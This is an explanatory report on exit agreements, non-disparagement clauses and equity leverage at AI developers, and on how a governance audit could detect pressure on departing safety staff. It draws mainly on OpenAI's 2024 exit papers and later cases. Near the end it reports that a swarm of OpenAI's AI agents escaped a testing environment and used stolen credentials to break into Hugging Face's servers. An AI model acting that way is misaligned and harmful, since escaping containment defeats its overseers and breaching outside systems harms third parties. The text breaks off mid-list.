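# Contract text and offboarding practice at AI developers: how an audit can detect pressure on departing staff

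## What can an exit agreement tell an auditor, and what can it not?

An exit agreement is a contract that an employer asks a departing employee to sign. In return for money or benefits, the employee usually gives up the right to sue and sometimes promises to keep quiet about the company. American lawyers often call it a severance or separation agreement. It is one document in offboarding, which is everything a company does when someone leaves, from the first conversation to the last payment or letter.

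Exit agreements at companies that develop advanced AI matter for public safety as well as employment. A departing employee may know that a safety test went badly or that managers overrode a safeguard, and the terms of departure can affect whether anyone outside the company hears of it. An auditor checking whether a developer deters such reports will probably ask for the exit agreement first, because it is short, dated and easy to produce. The auditor can learn from the text which promises the employee made, but not how much time she really had to consider them, what someone told her about her shares, or whether a lawyer wrote to her afterwards.

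### From notice to the last letter

In an invented case, Ruth has spent four years as a safety researcher at a privately held AI developer. Her manager knows she is unhappy with how the company handled a worrying test result. She gives notice on a Monday, and on Thursday she has an exit meeting with someone from human resources, who explains when her health insurance ends and mentions that some paperwork will follow. When Ruth asks about her shares, the HR employee says they will be fine once she has signed.

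On her last day at the company, Ruth receives an eleven-page exit agreement by email, with five working days to sign it. She asks for another fortnight to find a lawyer. The company replies in a friendly tone that it does not normally extend the deadline, and that she will want everything in order before the share sale in spring. She signs on the last evening. Eight months later she speaks on a panel about testing AI models, and a law firm sends her a demand letter that alleges a breach and threatens action unless she complies, but does not identify the offending remark. Nobody ever sues her, but she stops accepting invitations to speak.

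Ruth's eleven-page exit agreement contains very little of what pushed her towards silence. The deadline was in a covering email, the remark about her shares came in a meeting that nobody minuted, and the law firm wrote long after she had signed. An auditor who had only the contract would see a signature and fairly ordinary terms.

Ruth's deadline is realistic. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who found that two sets of exit papers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expired after seven days. By comparison, an American employee aged 40 or over must get at least 21 days to consider giving up age-discrimination claims, and seven more to change their mind. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) explains this rule in its employee guide, *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance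 Agreements*.

### The promises in the contract

Most exit agreements centre on a general release, a promise to give up legal claims against the company. The EEOC's sample wording describes a "complete and final settlement" of every claim the employee has or may have up to the date of the agreement. A general release does not restrict speech, so Ruth could sign one and still criticise her old employer, though she would have given up the right to bring most lawsuits over how it had treated her.

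A release must give the employee something of value to which they are not already entitled, which lawyers call consideration. According to the EEOC, pay for holiday already earned does not count. Vested equity is a share in the company or its profits that the employee has already earned, typically by staying for a set period. If the equity already belongs to the employee, permission to keep it seems unlikely to count either. Whether it fully belongs to them depends on the rules of the equity plan, which is a separate document.

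A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements, whereas truth is generally a defence to defamation. It also restricts more than a duty of confidentiality does, because a former employee could break it by repeating, with disapproval, a fact that the company itself had published. Some agreements also require the employee to keep the agreement secret, which prevents them from explaining why they won't comment.

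A carve-out is wording that exempts certain disclosures from these duties, such as reports to a regulator. Some exemptions apply even if the contract doesn't mention them. For example, a clause that takes away an employee's right to file a charge with the EEOC or help with its investigations is unenforceable. A carve-out helps only a departing employee who has read it and trusts it. It may also be too narrow. A promise that Ruth may report violations of law to the authorities does little for her if the test result that troubled her didn't involve one.

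### Why shares in a private company give the employer leverage

Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that company-run offers are the main way for staff to turn equity into cash before the company goes public. It also reported that the longer a company stays private, the more easily unsold equity becomes a tax and cash-flow problem for its holders.

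The company also decides who may sell. For its October 2025 share sale, OpenAI required staff to have held their shares for two years and capped each person's sales at $30 million, according to the news portal 凤凰网 (*还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元*, 2026). About 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock. About 75 of them reached the cap, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million each.

With this much money at stake, an employer can pressure former employees without confiscating anything, by leaving them off the list for the next sale so that they can't sell their shares. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes threats to take back vested equity or make it unsellable if departing employees refused to sign. In Ruth's case, one friendly sentence about the spring sale was enough to apply pressure.

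A stock market listing weakens this hold, because a shareholder who can sell through a broker no longer needs an invitation from a former employer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now trades on Nasdaq, and its staff could sell 10% of their shares on 19 November 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. They still had to wait to sell most of their shares. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but remains private. An auditor therefore has to ask when a person left as well as what they signed, since the same sentence about equity is more threatening before a listing than after it.

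### Design and operation

Checking how a company treats departing staff is part of what the literature calls a governance audit. *Auditing large language models* (2023) defines this as an assessment of an AI provider's organisational procedures, incentive structures and management systems, as distinct from a model audit, which examines what the AI system can do. Offboarding fits this definition because it is a procedure with strong incentives attached. Auditors need access to documents and people to carry out a governance audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also make governance, including safety culture, one of three things to examine at a leading developer, alongside its AI systems and computing hardware.

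The most useful distinction here comes from financial auditing, and is between the design of a control (a procedure meant to prevent or catch an error) and its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US-listed companies, requires auditors to test both. Under *AS 2201*, auditors test design by determining whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. They test operation by determining whether the control is working as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

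The standard concerns financial reporting, so applying it to departures is an analogy, though a close one. Suppose Ruth's employer has a written rule that every leaver gets 21 days and that nobody may link equity to signing. The design question is whether that rule, if followed, would leave a leaver free to report a safety problem. The operation question is whether Ruth got her 21 days. Her signature on the fifth working day suggests she did not, but some people sign early to be done with it, and only the covering email would settle it.

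The PCAOB also ranks the tests by how much evidence each ordinarily yields. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. Inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works, so an auditor cannot rely solely on a human resources director's assurance that nobody pressures departing staff. Reading the template agreement counts as inspection, but only of the control's design. To learn how the control operates, an auditor can use a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the final record using the same documents and systems that staff use. Here, the auditor would follow a single departure from notice to the last letter.

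Under the standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to show that a control is failing than to show that it works. But the standard also accepts that an effective control can have some deviations, so one overbearing email does not by itself establish a practice.

What an audit can detect depends on its level of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four. At the lowest level, which takes a few weeks to a few months, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. The next level takes months or longer and adds governance records and interviews with staff from several functions, so auditors can detect such gaps in the areas they examine. A quick review of exit agreements belongs to the lowest level, even if a lawyer reads them carefully.

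### Three gaps between the text and the departure

**Practice can be harsher than the text.** In Ruth's case, the terms are acceptable, but the people handling them hurry her and give her warnings. If the company has a rule against such conduct, the rule is not working in practice, and retraining the human resources team may help. If it has no rule on what staff may tell leavers, the fault lies in the design of the offboarding process, even though the contract is sound, and the company needs to write a rule.

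A company's practice can be milder than its contract. The contract may contain a severe clause, such as a lifelong ban on criticism backed by the loss of equity, that the company never uses. Executives may offer that record as a defence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that the company had never clawed anything back. The same article quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who said he had signed a non-disparagement agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity.

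Both statements can be true, because a departing employee has to decide before knowing what the company will do. Suppose Ruth's shares are worth $4 million and she thinks there is a 3% chance of losing them if she speaks out. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $120,000, which she bears alone, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. She cannot check her estimate against the company's enforcement file, and former colleagues bound to secrecy cannot tell her how the company treated them. Even a clause that no court would uphold may deter someone who does not know the law. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on unenforceable terms.

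An empty enforcement file is also ambiguous, because the company may be tolerant or everyone may have obeyed. In financial auditing, *AS 2201* bases the severity of a deficiency on whether there is a reasonable possibility of a misstatement getting through, regardless of whether one has occurred. By the same logic, a severe clause is a design defect even if the company has never invoked it. Private leniency does not fix the defect, but a written release sent to everyone who signed might, since the people who were afraid would then know that the clause no longer bound them.

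**Pressure in a document the leaver was not shown.** The exit agreement may be mild and the staff courteous while another document gives the company power over the leaver. An equity plan, for instance, may let the company cancel a former employee's shares or exclude her from share sales. Ruth acknowledged such a plan on her first day by ticking a box, but never received a copy. The clause starts to put pressure on her when she asks what happens if she refuses to sign the exit agreement and someone who has read the plan answers. Until then it deters nobody, but the company can use it at any time.

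A careful auditor can miss this gap, because the exit agreement may pass every test of design and operation. The mistake is in the choice of document. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general problem of an audit that is right about the item it examined but wrong about the company. Another PCAOB standard, *AS 1105*, partly addresses this by having auditors test whether the information a company hands over is complete, or test the company's controls over its completeness. For departures, that means collecting every document the exit agreement mentions and every document that governs the leaver's shares, including any that the leaver never received.

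### What goes missing when leavers stay silent

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were, but only weak duties to share it with governments. Current and former staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop any ban on risk-related criticism and to stop using vested economic benefits to punish it. Six signed anonymously, including two who had already left OpenAI. California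 and New York have since passed laws on advanced AI, but the basic imbalance of information remains.

Former staff matter here because they have seen how the developer works and no longer need the job. But if thirty safety researchers leave and none complains, they may have had nothing to complain about or may have signed agreements not to. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what the researchers signed and what they were told when they left.

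*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees with confidentiality agreements may fear that talking to an outside reviewer would itself break the contract. A former employee who has received a demand letter might well not return an auditor's call. Colleagues who left on good terms probably would, and their accounts would make the company's offboarding look gentler than it was.

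## What did OpenAI's exit papers and emails show in 2024?

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, left with a friendly message. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned", then added several days later that he worried the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Outsiders speculated about the reasons while former staff stayed quiet.

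On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that she had seen an exit agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The article did not establish whether Sutskever or Leike had signed.

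### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Piper named one person who had refused to sign the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity by leaving without signing. In comments on an online forum, he said the equity was hard to value but would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

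Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He had to weigh money he could lose immediately against the uncertain value of speaking later. Most people in that position would probably sign, including some who later think the public should know something.

Refusing left him only partly free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted on joining. He probably lost nothing by refusing, since OpenAI later told former staff that it had cancelled nobody's vested equity, but he did not know that at the time.

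### What OpenAI said in reply

OpenAI did not answer Piper before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company said this differed from the policy as they had understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

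Sam Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and promised that it would never do so over a refusal to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation", and said it should never have been in any document or communication. He wrote that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff more detail in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before his message, and he took the blame for the delay.

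According to this account, an old clause had survived by oversight, had cost nobody anything, and was already being removed before any journalist asked about it. Piper's follow-up article on 22 May drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox published the most important ones.

### The separation letter and the release

OpenAI (2024) sent people who resigned a separation letter and a general release. The letter is two pages long and mostly covers routine matters such as final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops. Equity at OpenAI took the form of units, which were interests in the profits of a holding company. Under one sentence in the letter, anyone who had vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

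The only thing a departing employee gets for signing the release is to keep the units she has already earned. She gives up every claim that the law lets her give up, including claims about whistleblowing. She must also keep the terms secret "now and forever". She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she is liable if any of them passes the terms on.

The non-disparagement clause bars disparaging or derogatory remarks to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, its directors and its equity holders, among others, if they are made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It has no end date and no exception for true statements. A researcher who said publicly that her old team had lacked time to test a model properly could argue that she meant to inform people, not to harm the company, but she would have to argue this in private arbitration,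 where the loser generally pays both sides' legal fees. A separate confidentiality paragraph requires departing staff to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing OpenAI's policies, staffing or practices.

If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover whatever the former employee had received under the agreement, expressly including equity. Someone who signed to protect their equity could therefore still lose it years later by speaking.

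The release does contain an exception that allows departing employees to file charges with a state or federal agency and give information to an agency's investigation. On paper, a safety researcher could therefore have answered a federal investigator's questions, but she had no similar permission to approach a journalist, an outside auditor or the public. The exception was also less useful for reporting AI risks, many of which are still unregulated, than for reporting discrimination or unpaid wages. If a court or agency ordered her to speak, the non-disparagement clause required her to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly.

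Two other paragraphs of the agreement might seem reassuring, but they are standard legal wording and give an auditor no reliable evidence of how an individual departure went. In one, the leaver declares that she is signing voluntarily and without "any duress or undue influence". In the other, she declares that she has not relied on any statement outside the agreement. Everyone who signed made both declarations, including anyone who had just received an email about losing her equity.

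Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". OpenAI might have answered that departing employees had never owned the equity unconditionally, because another agreement had always made it depend on a release.

### The agreement behind the units

Staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, a holding company that had an interest in a second company, Aestas, LLC. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, applies to the individuals behind the first company. Under its ordinary schedule, a quarter of an employee's interest vests after one year and the rest vests in monthly instalments over the next three years.

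Under the agreement, a departing member who does not deliver a general release within 60 days loses all her units, even vested ones, as of the day she left. She must also repay any distributions she has received since then. The release must be in a form "acceptable to the Company", but the company may not use it to take away certain rights, such as indemnification.

This clause asks only for a release of claims and does not mention criticism or secrecy. An employee who read it on joining would have expected to give up her right to sue, but would have had no particular reason to expect a lifelong ban on disparagement. OpenAI added that ban in the exit papers it sent to departing staff. An auditor could have found this discrepancy by comparing the two company documents, without interviewing anyone.

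The agreement gave OpenAI other powers over former staff:

- It could reduce a person's units to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", after removing her as a member on certain grounds. One of them was a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be materially adverse to the company's interests.
- It could buy out a former member at any time for the fair market value of her interest.
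- Its manager, an OpenAI entity, decided who could take part in a tender offer. Members could not otherwise transfer their interest without consent.

Vox described the power to cancel as covering any employee the company terminated. The clause in the Aestas agreement is somewhat narrower because it requires removal on one of the listed grounds. But "materially adverse" is a loose phrase, and a company could try to stretch it to cover damaging public criticism. The agreement gave former members no right to inspect the books, so they could not check there how OpenAI had used these powers against others.

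### What OpenAI's representatives wrote to leavers

The emails show how OpenAI representatives responded when departing staff asked for more time to review their exit papers. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week, and a representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When someone else asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that a failure to sign "could impact your equity" and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

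The seven-day limit was in the release, which became void if the leaver did not sign in time. But the Aestas agreement and the separation letter both gave her 60 days to deliver a release. If she left on 1 March and received the papers that day, the form would lapse on 8 March, but her units would be safe until 30 April. Between those dates, she could still save them only if OpenAI sent her a new form or accepted another one. The email about the seven days was accurate about the form but left out the 60-day period, which mattered more to her. She needed the extra week to find an adviser, who would probably have spotted this.

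Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and sent him new papers saying that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The new papers suggest that OpenAI's deadline was less firm than its emails implied. The new warning also left Altman's later statement literally true, since excluding someone from sales does not take back their units. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, and Vox put the equity at stake in the millions of dollars.

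Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. That answer covers people who join a competitor but not people who refuse to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning, and did not report that OpenAI had excluded anyone from a sale.

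Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure, but it gave no count, and people who pass their papers to a journalist are likely to be unhappier than others who left. The strongest evidence that the practice was general is the phrase "true for everyone", because it came from OpenAI's own representative. The printed forms also suggest that it was general. An auditor would still have wanted a random sample of departures, including people who asked for more time and got it.

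### Did the executives know?

Nothing in the leaked papers contradicts Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back vested equity. His statement that he had not known of the provision is harder to assess, because his name appears three times on the signature page of the Aestas agreement. He signed for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members, so the agreement could bind a member who had never read it.

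The cancellation clause is on page 51. A chief executive can sign a long agreement drafted by his lawyers without reading that far, so Altman's signatures prove that he was responsible for the document, not that he knew what was in it. Kwon's position was weaker because, as general counsel, he had signed the two-page separation letter, which mentions the 60 days in plain English. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release, whose first numbered paragraph names the vested units as the leaver's reward. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused but did not explain.

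What Altman knew made no difference to the person deciding whether to sign, but it matters to an auditor because the two possibilities call for different remedies. If he did not know, OpenAI lacked a working way to tell its chief executive what its staff were threatening in the company's name. If he did know, an auditor should not rely on his word about other parts of offboarding either.

Kwon's remark that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier is easier to check. It puts the discovery in April 2024, but Vox dated OpenAI's refusal to grant an extra week only to "this spring". If the refusal came after the discovery, OpenAI was still pressing people to sign terms it had already decided to change. Anyone with access to the mailbox could tell from the email dates which came first.

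### The release of former staff

Altman and other executives took questions about the exit contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and would release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

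OpenAI sent the message to former staff on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI assured them it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. OpenAI also acknowledged that recipients "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units, which is close to a written admission of the practice.

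Bloomberg reported that the message released a majority of former staff, but not all. Some of the others presumably had mutual clauses, and people with enough standing to negotiate one may also have known the most. OpenAI's announcement did not lift the duty of confidentiality, which covered the company's practices. When Piper published her second article, OpenAI also had not promised to let people sell their units regardless of whether they had signed or criticised the company.

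Outsiders also could not easily tell how many people the message had reached. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the others may have been released but seen no reason to announce it. Anyone OpenAI had not released still had to keep the terms secret, and so could not safely complain of being left out.

### Testimony in 2025 and 2026

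In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a federal court to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Most had worked on AI safety and policy. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the researcher Todor Markov attached a three-page declaration, which stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. According to Futurism, Markov was referring to an all-hands meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with his signature.

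Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was still in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration is good evidence that Altman denied knowledge in front of staff as well as in public. Markov seems to have inferred that the denial was false from the same signatures everyone else had seen. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman.

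The court never tested the declaration. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues then before her. Still, twelve people had put their names to a filing against OpenAI less than a year after the release, and at least one of them held a lot of its equity. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees had anonymously signed the open letter on the right to warn. Both groups are small and self-selected, so the difference is at most a hint that some former staff had become less afraid.

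The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, testified that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and that she left because she saw no other role there for the work she wanted to do. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony does not mention exit papers. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman on whether he had a history of deceiving people in business. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The dispute was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict does not establish what Altman knew about the exit agreements.

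### How much an auditor could have learned from the text

OpenAI's exit contracts were themselves severe, so people who cite the case as an example of a company whose conduct was worse than its contracts are only partly right. A lawyer who read the release for an hour would have found the seven-day deadline, the secrecy, the ban on criticism and the threat to the equity. In audit terms, the design had failed, and an auditor could have concluded this without examining how it operated.

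The emails also show that staff held departing employees to the short deadline and answered requests for more time with a reminder about money. With the emails, an auditor can compare the reason a representative gave ("by the book") with what the governing documents required, which the release alone does not allow. OpenAI's practice on cancelling units was apparently milder than its written terms. The best way to check this would be to compare the register of units with a list of everyone who left without signing, but OpenAI has published neither.

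Before May 2024, an outside auditor would also have had difficulty interviewing former staff about the release, because it allowed them to discuss its terms with their own accountants but not with the company's auditor. Anyone who answered the auditor's questions about the terms would have risked losing their equity, unless OpenAI had first waived the secrecy clause in writing.

The table sorts the main facts by where an auditor would have found them. The separation letter counts as another company document because all of the departing employee's promises were in the release.

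| Where an auditor would have found it | Fact | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreement | The release became void after seven days | Whether anyone received longer |
| Exit agreement | The leaver's only reward was keeping units she had already earned | Whether a court would have upheld the bargain |
| Exit agreement | Permanent secrecy about the terms, and a ban on disparagement with no end date | Whether OpenAI ever enforced either |
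| Exit agreement | OpenAI could recover equity after a breach | Whether it ever tried |
| Exit agreement | Leavers could give information to state and federal investigations | Whether leavers knew this |
| Another company document (separation letter, Aestas agreement) | Leavers had 60 days to deliver a release or lose their vested units | Why the form lapsed after seven |
| Another company document (Aestas agreement) | An OpenAI entity chose who could sell in a tender offer | Whether it excluded anyone for not signing |
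| Another company document (Aestas agreement) | Altman signed the agreement that contained the cancellation clause | Whether he had read the clause |
| Another company document (later papers sent to one leaver) | OpenAI warned him that he could not join future share sales unless he signed | Who authorised the warning |
| Email | A representative refused an extra week | How many others asked |
| Email | A representative warned that not signing could affect equity, and that this was "true for everyone" | Whether it was |
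| Email or internal message | Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier | Whether staff went on using it after that |
| Email | OpenAI told former staff in May 2024 that it had cancelled no vested units | Who did not receive the message |
| Leaver's testimony | Kokotajlo left without signing and expected to lose his equity | How many others signed because of the same fear |
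| Leaver's testimony | Altman told staff at a meeting that he had not known of the clause | Whether that was true |

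## What is known about departures at other AI developers, and at OpenAI since?

OpenAI's exit papers are unusually well documented because Vox obtained and published them. There is less evidence about other developers, and hardly any about some of them. The strongest evidence is one company's own admission and one arbitrator's order, since neither depends on a former employee's memory or goodwill. Accounts by named former staff are somewhat weaker, and second-hand reports from people who cannot reveal their sources are the weakest.

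### Anthropic

At the end of June 2024, six weeks after Piper's first article on OpenAI, Oliver Habryka posted a related allegation about Anthropic on LessWrong, an online forum he runs where many AI safety researchers write. He said he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked at least some staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. He added that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

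Nobody could check this claim, because the people who could have confirmed it were bound to secrecy. But within days Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded much of it in a reply on the forum. He wrote that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had started removing the terms from its standard agreements at the beginning of June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

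McCandlish described some of the old agreements as unclear about whether signatories could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, replied that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. An auditor could check Anthropic's description against Nanda's by reading his agreement.

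The bargain was milder than OpenAI's because it offered departing employees severance pay in return for silence, while OpenAI's stood to lose what they had already earned. People who resign often get no severance offer, so the clause may not have applied to many of those who left in protest. But the secrecy made a former employee's silence just as hard for outsiders to interpret as at OpenAI.

McCandlish's promise not to enforce also left Anthropic to judge what counted as a safety concern. In October 2024 the company put a firmer commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. Under that version, no non-disparagement clause could stop someone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed. The rule is sound as written, but Anthropic has said little publicly about whether its human resources staff explain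 it to departing employees.

The best-known departure from Anthropic is that of Jacob Coxon in September 2026. After three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, he announced on X that he was resigning because both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

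The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, was that Coxon had given up his equity to leave. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. People who leave before a vesting date normally lose their unvested equity, whatever they later say about the company. Daniel Kokotajlo's case at OpenAI was different, because he believed he was giving up equity he had already earned so that he would be free to criticise the company.

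Coxon's loss is therefore not evidence that Anthropic pressed him to keep quiet. It illustrates how a vesting schedule can delay a warning, since an employee with the same worries and less resolve might have waited until November. His posts show that one former employee was willing to criticise Anthropic to a huge audience. To learn whether others felt as free, an auditor would have to ask people who left without posting.

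### Meta

Meta is the clearest example of a technology company enforcing an exit agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until it dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which is mainly about the conduct of Facebook's executives, their dealings with the Chinese government and the company's role in Myanmar, rather than AI safety.

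Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks until the case had been heard in full. He did not decide whether her allegations were true, and under a clause of this kind he did not need to. The order did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale, and it became a bestseller.

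Wynn-Williams still testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April, mainly about Meta and China. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. She had not yet had to pay, according to reports at the time.

This is strong evidence about enforcement, because it rests on a formal order against a named person. Almost eight years passed between her departure and the order, so an auditor who looked only at recent enforcement would have found nothing against her for most of that time. The case is much weaker evidence about offboarding, because it does not establish what anyone at Facebook told her in 2017, how long she had to decide, or what Meta's AI researchers sign today. Those researchers can still learn of the order from the news, and a clause that their employer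 has enforced once is presumably more frightening than one it has never used.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

The 2024 open letter on the right to warn provides very little evidence about what Google DeepMind asks of departing staff. Two of the letter's thirteen signatories came from DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but one of them, Nanda, still worked there and had a secret agreement with Anthropic, not DeepMind. The letter was also addressed to AI companies in general.

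Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some researchers in Britain to non-compete agreements, which barred them from joining competitors for up to a year while the company continued to pay them. These agreements don't restrict what a person can say, but they could still discourage safety reporting, because someone who depends on a former employer for up to a year of salary has a reason not to annoy it. No public case shows this happening at DeepMind.

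At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the best-documented dispute with a departing employee is over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. Nothing in the allegation suggested that he had tried to warn anyone about a danger.

Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post ranking Grok below some OpenAI models for coding, or lose his job. He resigned instead. He said xAI treated the post as a leak of confidential information, though he considered it an opinion. A company that threatens dismissal over a coding ranking might well react more sharply to a post about a failed safety test.

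An auditor can tell these disputes apart by looking at what the company is trying to stop. A lawsuit to recover source code protects a commercial interest that most people would regard as legitimate, while a demand to withdraw a remark about a dangerous test result does not. But one confidentiality clause often covers both the code and the test result. A researcher may also need to reveal some technical detail to explain why she is worried, and the company can then call the conversation a leak while she calls it a warning.

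### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

That is roughly what happened at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In July the company had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff.

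Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October.

OpenAI said publicly of the dismissed researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it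 did not list them.

The three gave their account in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on X. Each described a different problem:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.
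- Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had granted her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
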